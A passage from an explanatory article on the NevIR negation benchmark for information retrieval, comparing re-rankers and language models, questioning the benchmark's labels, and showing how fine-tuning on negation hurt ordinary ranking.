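| Jina base | Cross-encoder, 278 million | 65.2% |
| Rank1-32B | Reasoning model that judges each passage | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | Language model that sees both passages | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning model that sees both passages | 77.3% |

Larger MonoT5 models do better than smaller ones, but size can't be the main factor overall, since Jina base beat models 10 to 25 times as large. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that Jina base had more or better training data with negation, which MS MARCO largely lacks. GPT-4o and o3-mini had the advantage of comparing the two paragraphs directly, while Rank1 and the cross-encoders scored them one at a time. Both OpenAI models are well over a year old, so the best current models may do better.

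Jina base, the re-ranker that scored slightly below BM25 on DRUID, can often tell which of two similarly worded passages fits a question, yet it still chose wrong passages when they shared more words with the query. A ranker can also get a NevIR pair right without using much grammar. It could solve the nickel pair by matching "not" in the question with "except" in the paragraph and giving that match enough weight, without working out what the exception applies to.

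### The newest results, and doubts about the labels

In the original test, a ranker is given only the two paragraphs. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the pairs among the other passages that three retrievers had found, then re-ranked the top 20 with two models. One was BAAI's *bge-reranker-v2-m3*, a cross-encoder built on the encoder BGE-M3. The other was Qwen3-14B, an open language model that reasons before grading each passage from 0 to 4. The cross-encoder got 43.4% of 1,363 pairs right and Qwen got 59.0%, compared with 10.8% for the retrievers' combined scores.

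Qwen's result depends partly on how the researchers handled ties. Qwen gave both paragraphs the same grade for 27% of the questions, usually the top grade, and the researchers then ordered them by the retrievers' scores. When the grades differed, the right paragraph came first 92% of the time. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from ties, as one would expect if Qwen gave both paragraphs high grades for being on the right topic.

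Some of the pairs may not have a clear answer. Weller and colleagues report perfect human scores, but only from three people who each ranked ten pairs. Bian and colleagues had 76 development questions reviewed, and the review found no clear preference for 23 of them. For 52 of the others, both paragraphs were among the candidates, and the review contradicted the official label in 5 of those cases. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, used a language model to classify the 225 validation pairs and found no negation in 31 of them. The models they tested generally did better with words such as "not" than with negative prefixes (as in "unlocked") or verbs that imply a negative (such as "refuse").

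Training on NevIR's own examples raises the scores but can make a model worse at ordinary ranking. In the reproduction, MonoT5-base went from 34.9% to 71.3%, and it also improved on ExcluIR, a separate test with queries that exclude something, such as flowers other than tulips. The gains did not carry over to ExcluIR for the bi-encoder, ColBERT and the language model that van den Elsen and colleagues trained in the same way. On a sample of MS MARCO questions, however, MonoT5-base's MRR@10 fell to 0.16. Choosing the training checkpoint by its results on both NevIR and MS MARCO kept this at 0.30, with no loss on NevIR. The bi-encoder's MRR@10 fell to 0.06. In one example, it ranked passages about other famous people above passages about the person named in the query, apparently because training on negation had weakened its use of exact matches, which it still needed.
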